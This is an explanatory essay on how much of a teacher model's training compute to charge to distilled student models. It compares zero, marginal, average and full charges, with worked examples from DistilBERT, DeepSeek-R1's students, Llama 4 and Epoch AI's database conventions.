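# How much of a teacher model's training compute to charge to its distilled students

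## Distillation, training compute and the ways to charge for a teacher

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. A good student comes close to its teacher's ability at a fraction of the size, and training it takes far less computing power ("compute") than training the teacher did. How much less depends partly on whether the student's total includes some of the compute used to train the teacher, which is often large. Anyone measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to include.

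The training compute attributed to DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, depends heavily on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. Google researchers presented the teacher, BERT, in 2018. BERT was big and costly to run, so the next year developers at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, distilled a smaller version, as Quanta Magazine recounts. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe a student with 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 110 million in BERT-base, the version of BERT they used for comparison. On GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, the student scored 77.0 and BERT-base 79.5, so the student kept about 97% of the teacher's score. The usual figure for DistilBERT's training compute is 3% of the original BERT's, and it comes from *Three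 issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends.

If BERT's training compute is set to 1, DistilBERT's own training used 0.03. If only that 0.03 counts, DistilBERT reached roughly BERT's level with about 33 times less compute. If ten students split the teacher's compute equally, each one's total is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, and the gain shrinks to about 8 times. If the teacher's compute is all charged to one student, there is no gain, because the total is 1.03, slightly more than BERT's.

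The 3% figure is uncertain. Sanh and colleagues give no figure for BERT's compute. They compare their run with that of RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT's design. DistilBERT trained on 8 graphics processors for about 90 hours, and RoBERTa trained on 1,024 processors of the same family for one day. That is about 720 processor-hours against 24,576, or 2.9%, and Epoch AI's figure may well come from this comparison. RoBERTa's training run was much longer than BERT's, so DistilBERT's compute was probably more than 3% of BERT's. The sums above are best taken as an illustration of the rules.

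DistilBERT also started with parameters copied from BERT. Its developers built the student from every second layer of the teacher and then trained it. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than the 2.96 points lost by removing the part of the training that imitated BERT's predictions. Some of the compute spent on BERT therefore carried over to DistilBERT directly through the copied parameters.

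Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), repeats the 3% figure to illustrate how distillation might explain large gains in training efficiency. He adds in a note that analysts typically count only the small model's compute, not the compute used to train the large one, so a big efficiency gain appears in the data.

### Two forms of distillation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (BERT and DistilBERT fill in hidden words instead, but the principle is the same.) Ordinary training uses only the token that actually appears in the text and raises its probability. In the original form of distillation, training moves the student's whole list of probabilities towards the teacher's.

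Sanh and colleagues give an example of what the list adds. When the last word was hidden in a sentence beginning "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life", followed by a long tail of reasonable options such as "future", "story" and "world". A student trained on these probabilities can learn about all the plausible words from a single example, whereas ordinary training would show it only the word in the text.

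Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study that supplies much of the accounting below, write the quantity that training reduces, for each token, as

loss = −τ² · Σ p · log q

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability for an entry and q the student's. The models compute these probabilities from raw scores called logits, after dividing the scores by a "temperature" τ; a higher temperature flattens the list and gives unlikely tokens more weight. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one in any proportion. Busbridge and colleagues used the teacher's signal alone, with τ = 1. DistilBERT's developers combined it with the ordinary loss and a further term that pulled the student's internal states towards the teacher's.

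In the other form of distillation, developers prompt the teacher and train the student on the text it writes. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than the full list, but anyone who can send the teacher prompts can use this method, without access to its internals. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens, based on an alleged 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. The same newsletter points out that "distillation" strictly means training on the full probabilities. Common usage now includes both forms, and the accounting problem is the same for both, since either way the student draws on a teacher that somebody paid to train.

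### What it costs to train a model and to run one

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D are enough to approximate training compute well.

A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to process one token, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This is a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about 4N FLOP. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, while running the finished model over the same tokens takes about 2ND.

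Distillation uses compute both to train the student and to run the teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gives the total as 6 × student parameters × tokens, plus 2 × teacher parameters × tokens. If both models process the same tokens, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and DistilBERT has 66 million, so by this formula running BERT-base added about 56% to the compute for training DistilBERT (110 ÷ (3 × 66) ≈ 0.56). The 720 processor-hours presumably cover both, so the 3% figure would already include a small amount of compute for the teacher.

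When a student is trained on text generated by its teacher, generating that text can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so one forward pass over that much text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much. Counting drafts that the developers generated and discarded would add to the smaller figure, but hardly enough to close the gap. The compute charged to a student of R1 for its teacher therefore depends almost entirely on whether R1's training is counted.

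### Measures of progress

Researchers get evidence about progress by comparing models' training compute with what the models can do. Ho defines the compute efficiency gain as the factor by which better methods or data cut the training compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by that factor. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP.

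The compute-halving time is the time it takes for the training compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. A halving time of eight months means the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, which most authors round to 3.

Eight months is also the historical reference point. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered evaluations of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They began from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L at guessing the next token:

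L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The equation then multiplies parameters and data by factors that grow exponentially with time, so a later model is treated as if it had more parameters and more training tokens than it really has. Fitting the equation to the data gives one doubling time for effective parameters and another for effective data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

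Ho and colleagues' estimate is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. The first version of the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the later conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months around the same central figure. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers often train a model on a teacher's written answers.

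Ho and colleagues also caution that their work gives no compelling evidence that developers can make extremely small models perform as well as much larger ones by applying all the modern improvements. Some of those improvements may do little at small scale, and later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) support this, showing much smaller gains at low compute. The equation's inputs are a model's parameters, training tokens, publication date and error. None of these records a teacher, so any distilled model in a dataset of this kind is charged nothing for its teacher's training.

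Halving times measure catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a capability level, finds the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, and draws a line through them. For 2023 to 2025, the lines give halving times of 2 to 2.9 months, far shorter than the historical figure. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the gain from better methods and data in the best capability attainable with a given compute budget.

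Ho observes that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can distil the resulting model and reach its level with much less compute, but cannot go beyond that level by using another 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation. He therefore says that the usual definition of effective compute breaks down somewhat for distilled models. Under that definition, a tenfold efficiency gain should be equivalent to ten times as much training compute at any scale, but the gain from distillation applies only below the level of the best teacher.

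Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than their teachers did, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in its day, came partly from distilling GPT-4.5. Still, the main effect of a strong teacher is to bring cheaper models up to a level that a more expensive model has already reached.

Businesses and policymakers tend to care about a related measure, the fixed-capability cost curve, which tracks the cost over time of training or running a model that reaches a set benchmark score. When measured in money, the training cost falls because hardware gets cheaper and methods get more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of this fall. More actors can afford to train a model to a given performance, and each actor can get more performance for its budget. The paper predicts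 that the largest investors will continue to pioneer new capabilities even as older ones spread.

Distillation affects the curve for running a model differently. DistilBERT took 410 seconds for a pass over one of the GLUE tasks on an ordinary processor, while BERT-base took 668. Users get that saving no matter what share of BERT's training an analyst assigns to DistilBERT, although a developer may raise the price to recover some of the teacher's cost.

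### The compute bill

Busbridge and colleagues wanted to know when distillation makes better use of compute than ordinary training, so they had to say what a distilled model costs. Their equation has three terms:

compute ≈ 3·F(Nₛ)·Dₛ + δ₁·F(Nₜ)·Dₛ + δ₂·3·F(Nₜ)·Dₜ

The subscript s stands for the student and t for the teacher. F(N) is the compute needed for a forward pass on one token. The first term is the compute used to train the student on its Dₛ tokens. Its factor of 3 covers a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes twice as much compute. The second term is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's tokens to get the teacher's probabilities. The third is the compute used to train the teacher on its Dₜ tokens.

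With F(N) ≈ 2N, the student's training compute is the usual 6ND. Busbridge and colleagues use a longer expression for F(N) because they study small models with long contexts, for which attention takes too much compute to ignore. The simpler approximation is enough for comparing the rules.

The factor δ₁ sets how much of the compute for the teacher's forward passes is counted, from none at 0 to all at 1, and δ₂ does the same for the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues allow values in between but use only 0 and 1, which gives four scenarios. The right-hand column of the table shows the compute for each scenario in a hypothetical case where a student with 7 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens and a teacher with 70 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion. The figures are multiples of the compute for the student's own training, 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

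| Scenario | δ₁ | δ₂ | When it applies | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 0 | The teacher adds no cost; other uses have paid for it in full | 1 |
| Teacher inference | 1 | 0 | The teacher already exists, or its developer also wants it for serving users; only running it for the student costs extra | 4.3 |
| Teacher pre-training | 0 | 1 | The teacher needs training, but the developer stores its outputs and reuses them | 101 |
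| Teacher pre-training and inference | 1 | 1 | The developer trains the teacher and runs it, all for a single student | 104.3 |

The paper's practical advice depended on the scenario. Distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain budget when a teacher already existed. If the teacher still had to be trained and would have only one student, ordinary training was the better use of compute.

Busbridge and colleagues were advising developers on how to spend a budget. An analyst assessing how efficient finished models were has a slightly different task and can use any of four charging rules. All four start from own compute, the FLOP used to train the student itself.

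A zero charge stops there. Both switches are at 0, and the invented student costs 1.

A marginal charge adds whatever teacher compute would not have been spent without this student. If the teacher exists anyway, that is only the forward passes, so δ₁ is 1, δ₂ is 0 and the total is 4.3. If a developer trains the teacher solely to distill one student, the marginal charge covers the teacher's training as well, and the total is 104.3. The charge falls to zero if a new student reuses outputs that were generated and stored for an earlier one. It should also be close to zero for codistillation, which Meta used for some of its Llama 4 models, because the student trains alongside a larger model that is still in training and has to make forward passes on those tokens anyway.

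An average charge counts the student's own compute, the compute used to run the teacher for this student, and a share of the teacher's training compute. In the equation, δ₂ becomes a fraction, which Busbridge and colleagues' notation permits, though none of their scenarios uses one. With ten students and equal shares, δ₂ is 0.1 and the total is 1 + 3.3 + 10 = 14.3. An analyst could also divide the teacher's training compute by use. If the teacher processes 100 trillion tokens in its working life and the student's distillation accounts for 1 trillion of them, the share is 1% and the total is 5.3. These two average charges differ by a factor of nearly three because one divides by students and the other by tokens.

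A full charge assigns all of the teacher's training compute to a student, 104.3 in the example. If the teacher has several students, the same training run is counted once for each, so the totals add up to more compute than anyone used.

The hypothetical student's training compute is about 100 times higher under the full charge than under the zero charge. At the historical rate, with the compute needed for a given capability halving every eight months, a 100-fold reduction would take about four and a half years. The equation also covers only one generation of teacher. The teacher may itself have been distilled from an earlier model, and an analyst who charges for the teacher's training has to decide whether to charge for the earlier model's training too.

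## The case for charging nothing

The main argument for charging nothing is that the teacher's compute is a sunk cost. Once a company has trained a teacher, no later choice can recover that compute, and a developer who wants to match the teacher's abilities today needs to spend compute only on a student. A zero charge also spares the analyst from deciding how to treat earlier generations of teachers.

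In the earlier hypothetical, training the teacher took 100 times as much compute as training the student. Suppose the student matches the teacher on the tests that matter. Another developer with access to the teacher could then train a similar student with a small fraction of the teacher's training compute. A government estimating how many companies could train such a model next year should leave out the teacher's training, because including it would suggest a barrier that no longer exists.

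The sunk-cost argument does not quite justify a charge of zero, because running the teacher for a new student takes new compute, 3.3 times the student's own in the hypothetical case. This compute is small enough to ignore for students that learn from a few billion tokens of generated text, as DeepSeek-R1's students did.

MIRI's technical governance team applied similar reasoning in a December 2025 post, partly in reply to researchers who had excluded distilled models from a comparable analysis. Developers catching up to a capability can use the first model that reached it. They can have it write synthetic data (training text produced by a model), train students on its probabilities, or give it research and engineering work that makes later training runs more efficient. The team expects developers to do these things by default, so it sees no principled reason to exclude the models that benefit.

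Counting AI contributions to research and engineering strengthens the case for a zero charge. An analyst who charges a student for the model that wrote its training text would need a reason not to charge it for the model that wrote its training code. As more developers use AI systems throughout their work, almost every new model will depend partly on earlier ones, and any positive charge will require a hard-to-defend boundary between the contributions that count and those that don't.

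Outsiders often cannot tell which models had teachers. Sometimes a developer tells them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve a larger or more expensive model, a remark quoted in *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's public table of large models. Otherwise outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as comparisons of the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. The results of these comparisons could mean that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of synthetic text, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give them.

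MIRI's post makes an exception for teachers that other developers cannot use. It gives the example of a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. It also notes that many levels of access would rule out some uses of a model.

With this exception, the compute needed to catch up depends on who is trying. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and collect its full output probabilities. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders may get only text. Codistillation is even harder for outsiders to copy because it needs a teacher that is still in training. If the company keeps the model to itself, only the company can use it as a teacher, and everyone else has to match it by other means.

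### What Epoch AI's figures include

MIRI's team took its compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so Epoch AI's conventions largely determined how much training compute the analysis counted for a distilled model. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, defines training compute as the total for pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset). The database has fields for the base model that a developer fine-tuned and for the compute used in fine-tuning, but no field for a teacher model.

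Epoch AI's companion guide, *Estimation*, explains that total training compute includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model that serves as a component. When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI uses the usual 6ND formula, which has no term for training or running a teacher.

Epoch AI's estimates add pre-training and post-training compute but exclude other uses, such as generating synthetic data, according to a note to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

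Epoch AI treats distillation the same way in its entry for Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on the next-token probabilities of a larger model. *Compute-intensive models* lists its training compute as 6 × 9 billion parameters × 8 trillion tokens, or 4.32 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure includes only the student's own compute, not the compute used to train the teacher or run its forward passes.

A little teacher compute may still enter the database by accident. If Epoch AI has to estimate compute from processor-hours, and the same processors ran both the teacher and the student, the estimate will include both. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, which avoids this.

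The omitted compute for generating synthetic data can be noticeable. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for phi-4, which took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

Epoch AI does count earlier compute when a developer starts from another model's parameters. For example, LG AI Research fine-tuned EXAONE Deep 7.8B from an earlier model of its own, and the table adds the earlier model's 4.21 × 10²³ FLOP to the 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP used for fine-tuning. A new model's total includes the compute used to train any parameters it starts from, but not the compute used to train a model whose text or probabilities it learns from.

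Sunk costs cannot explain this difference, as one of R1's students shows. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on text that R1 had generated. One pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model of this size. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this size. If all sunk compute is excluded, the student's total is about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. If the base model's compute is included, as it is in Epoch AI's database, the student's total is nearly as large as R1's.

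A defender of the convention can answer that inherited parameters are part of the finished model, whereas a teacher's outputs are training data, and analysts do not charge models for the work of producing their data. This distinction is workable, although DistilBERT fits both categories because it copies layers from its teacher and also trains on the teacher's outputs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead excludes open resources but counts teacher models.

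Epoch AI does not claim that its convention suits every purpose. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a paper it wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind, warns that regulators who count only the student's training run may underestimate what distilled models can do, because the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn.

### How far rivals' models help followers

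Charging nothing is most relevant to developers with little compute who hope to learn from a competitor's model. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a newsletter published in April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether developers in that position could make up a tenfold gap by being more efficient, and judged that training on the outputs of leading models was their most promising method.

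Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence on the size of the gain is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the students needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a mathematics test. This difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to general ability.

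Broader comparisons point to smaller gains. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper bound on the efficiency gain from distillation in this case. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. These comparisons measure tokens and parameters, and it is unclear how either converts into compute.

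Students also lose ability as they get smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while its students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Strong reasoning across many settings usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and followers would probably have to do that training themselves. The leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

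Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably does not close it. Followers who need only a narrow set of abilities can save much more compute. None of the comparisons includes any teacher compute, so these gains assume a zero charge, and any positive charge would reduce them.

Developers who distill a closed model usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes several whose developers published too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the model's benchmark scores and gave it the lowest confidence rating, "speculative". Speculative estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction, which for GPT-4o is about 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

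Using such an estimate to charge a student would also be circular, because the estimate is inferred from capability and the analyst wants to know how much capability developers are getting from their compute. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude such estimates when analyzing how benchmark scores relate to compute. A zero charge avoids the problem because it needs no information about the teacher. That is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence of how much compute the zero charge omits.

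### What a low follower's cost leaves open

Even if followers can reach a capability with little compute, the field might still have needed much more without a teacher. In the hypothetical case, the second developer uses about 4% as much compute as the first, including the compute for running the teacher, so together they use about 104% of the first developer's total. Under a zero charge, the compute needed to reach the capability appears to fall a hundredfold. An analyst who attributed that entire fall to better training methods would conclude that the first developer could have used 1% of its compute. The student's results don't support that conclusion, because the student learned from a model that the first developer still had to build.

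Defenders of the zero charge can accept this because they are measuring something else. MIRI's post separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier and names distillation as one reason why catching up may be faster. Defenders can also say that every published training figure leaves out earlier spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models among the uses of compute that precede a final run. Better data also counts as progress already. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that improvements in data quality may account for most of the measured gains in software efficiency. Defenders can treat a teacher's outputs as one more improvement in data.

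Leaving out a teacher's training compute is only partly comparable to leaving out other compute, such as that used for experiments. Developers run experiments for all kinds of models, so omitting them affects the estimates for both teachers and students, whereas omitting the teacher's training lowers the estimates only for distilled models. If distilled models make up a growing share of the most efficient ones, the estimated rate of progress will rise even if methods for training without a teacher improve no faster than before.

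Followers' costs also might not keep falling if new teachers stopped appearing. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of fixed quality about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes most of this fall to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, which then reach levels of quality that used to require a bigger model. If training costs follow the same pattern, their decline also depends on a steady supply of better teachers.

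In a comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a reader objected that distillation would not produce such a large and continuing improvement, because it gives small models a large, sudden boost only once, when developers first adopt it. If the reader is right, later progress would depend less on new teachers. However, an estimate based on the years when developers were adopting distillation would include that boost and overstate the later rate of progress.

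Defenders can reply that existing teachers will not disappear. Anyone who has downloaded R1 can keep using it, so the abilities it can pass on will still take little compute to reproduce even if nobody trains a better model. They can add that catch-up progress assumes there is a leader, and that leading companies have kept producing new models. These points support a zero charge well for capabilities that some available model already has. They give much less support to a forecast about capabilities that no model has reached, because the forecaster must also assume that someone will pay to train the next teacher and let others use it.

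## The case for charging only the added cost of teaching

The marginal charge is the compute a developer would have saved by not making the student. It suits a developer deciding whether to train one more model, because it counts only the compute that depends on that decision. An analyst who applies it to a finished model has to work out what the developer would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on whether the comparison starts before or after the teacher was trained.

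### The short run and the long run

In the short run the teacher already exists, so the student is charged only for the teacher's forward passes on top of its own compute. In the earlier hypothetical, with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the total was 4.3 times the student's own compute.

In the long run, a developer can plan the teacher with students in mind. Suppose it would have trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens for its own users, but extends the run to 10 trillion so that a student can learn from a better model. The extra 2 trillion tokens take 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times the student's own compute, so the student's marginal charge rises from 4.3 to 24.3 times its own compute.

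If the developer extends the run for five students, it would probably still have extended it for any four of them. The marginal charge for each student therefore leaves out the extension, while the marginal charge for all five together includes it. An analyst has to choose whether to apply the rule to single models or to families.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A developer could therefore train a small teacher for a long time and use it in place of a larger one with the same loss, and it would take less compute to run. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter teacher with an equally good one half its size would cut the compute for the forward passes from 3.3 to 1.7 times the student's own compute. When the compute budget had to cover everything, including the teacher's training, the best teacher was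 only slightly larger than the student, and with more compute it was better to train the teacher for longer than to make it bigger. Improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the teacher is too strong for the student and makes it worse.

A developer that plans well would rarely train a teacher just to distill one student, because ordinary training is a better use of compute in that case. Most teachers have other uses. If those uses alone justify training the teacher, even the long-run charge includes only the compute the developer added for the students.

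### Running the teacher over every token

When a student matches the teacher's probabilities on all of its training text, the ratio of the compute for the teacher's forward passes to the compute for training the student is

2NₜDₛ / (6NₛDₛ) = Nₜ / (3Nₛ)

The ratio of the teacher's added compute to the student's training compute doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If the teacher is nine times the student's size, its forward passes take three times as much compute as training the student, so the total is four times the student's training compute.

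The teacher's forward passes can take more compute than its training did if the student trains on more than three times as many tokens as the teacher did. For students of up to about 3 billion parameters and budgets of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues calculated that the best plan divides compute about evenly between training the student and running the teacher, and puts much less into training the teacher. In these cases, a short-run marginal charge covers most of the compute spent on the teacher.

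Developers can spread the compute for the teacher's forward passes across several students by storing the teacher's outputs. If the teacher is nine times the size of each student, and ten students of equal size learn from one stored set, the average addition falls from 3 times a student's own training compute to 0.3 times. According to a guide from MaxText, a software library for training language models, storing outputs instead of running the teacher at every training step is cheapest when the teacher is expensive to run and the developer plans several student experiments.

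A FLOP count leaves out storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the full lists of probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would fill about 200 petabytes. Keeping only the most probable entries greatly reduces this, and Busbridge and colleagues tested such shortened lists.

Some methods make reuse harder. MaxText runs the teacher at every step when developers want the student to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher evaluates it token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* recommends this method as a form of post-training that takes little compute, but the teacher has to process each student's text separately because each student generates different text.

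Published measurements of the compute that teaching adds are rare. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for two small models released in September 2024, gives one. Meta trained these students, with 1.23 billion and 3.21 billion parameters, on up to 9 trillion tokens, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as targets. Generating the teachers' outputs took 86,000 processor-hours, about a tenth of the roughly 830,000 spent training the students.

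The formula gives a larger addition. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher over 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 60% of the 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train both students. Running the 70-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens takes more than five times the students' training compute. At 390 trillion operations per second, the rate per processor that Meta later reported for training a much larger model, 86,000 processor-hours provide about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a tenth of what the 70-billion-parameter teacher would have needed, so that teacher almost certainly processed only a small part of the text.

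The same calculation suggests that processor-hours may understate the compute that teaching adds. If the teachers did run at that rate, their forward passes took about half as many operations as the formula gives for training the students. The two measures could differ because training small models often uses large processors inefficiently, or because the students' hours included other work.

### Generating text for DeepSeek-R1's students

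Teaching through generated text usually needs far fewer tokens. The developers' paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 804,745 samples for the model's students, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Generating that much text takes about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the earlier rough figure. Running the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter teacher over a trillion tokens would take more than 400 times as much.

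The estimate leaves out text that the developers threw away. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, and for each one they generated several answers and kept only correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating the whole dataset took 5,000 processor-hours, out of 147,000 used to turn an existing base model into R1. Even at 390 trillion operations per second, which is probably much too fast for generating text, 5,000 hours would provide only 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1.

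The addition can still be large compared with the students' own fine-tuning. The developers trained each student on the data two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so generating the data added 13% to 19%. For the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, generating the data took about three to four times as much compute as the fine-tuning. But all six students used the same samples, and generating them added only 3% to 5% to their combined fine-tuning compute. These percentages would be far smaller if they included the pre-training of the models that the developers fine-tuned.

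The strict marginal charge is close to zero for all six students because DeepSeek used the same samples to train R1 itself. The reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, and some of the rest came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek would have generated essentially the same text if it had never made the students. Another developer who prompted R1 for a new dataset would have to count the compute used to generate it.

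Rules on reporting compute already differ on whether to count this cost. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as part of a model's training compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. For students taught with generated text, the EU's approach comes close to charging only the short-run marginal cost of teaching.

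### Llama 4 Behemoth

Llama 4 Behemoth is harder to classify, because Meta trained it alongside a student but did not release it with the student. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced two downloadable models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth as their teacher. Behemoth uses 288 billion of its nearly 2 trillion parameters for each token, while Scout and Maverick use 17 billion each. By the formula, running Behemoth over a student's training text takes 288 ÷ (3 × 17), or about 5.6 times the compute used to train the student.

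Meta avoided most of that compute for Maverick through codistillation, in which the student learns from probabilities that the teacher calculates for its own training anyway. Meta wrote that codistillation "amortizes" the compute for the forward passes for the majority of the student's training data. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on new data added for the student. Since a majority is more than half, the separate passes should have taken less than 2.8 times Maverick's own compute, and possibly far less. Meta also credited Scout's quality to distillation from Behemoth, but explicitly described codistillation only for Maverick.

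The long-run charge depends on why Meta trained Behemoth, whose full run would take about eight times as much compute as the training of its two students, Scout and Maverick, combined. A comment under the forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimates about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Behemoth. Multiplying 6 × 288 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens, the approximate size of Meta's overall training mixture, gives nearly the same figure. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a Stanford research center's assessment of what Meta discloses, lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, which puts their own compute at about 4.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

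Meta had more than one purpose for Behemoth, which it called both a teacher for its new models and its most powerful model yet. It wrote that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because training was still under way. If Meta would have trained it anyway, the marginal charge for the students excludes Behemoth's training. Meta's *Llama 4* download page offers Scout and Maverick but not Behemoth. If Behemoth's only purpose was to teach those two, the marginal charge for the pair includes its training and comes to about nine times their own compute.

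Under the marginal rule, whether to charge Behemoth's training to Scout and Maverick seems to depend on what Meta planned when it committed the compute. If Meta trained Behemoth mainly to release it, it would have trained the model even without Scout and Maverick, and dropping the release later would not change that. The compute for an abandoned flagship would then be charged to no released model, even though two released models learned from it, which is somewhat uncomfortable. Outsiders also have little evidence of Meta's plans beyond an announcement meant to promote its models.

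Timing limits how much of the teacher's training compute can be charged to its students. Meta released Scout and Maverick while Behemoth was still in training, and nothing Behemoth learned afterwards could have helped those versions. Even an analyst who thinks Meta trained Behemoth entirely for its students should count only the compute used before they stopped learning from it.

### Charges that fall short of the total

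Charging each student only its marginal compute leaves the teacher's training compute uncharged. Suppose the hypothetical teacher has ten students and runs separately for each. The students' charges add up to 43 times one student's own compute, but the developer used 143 times that amount, including 100 times for training the teacher.

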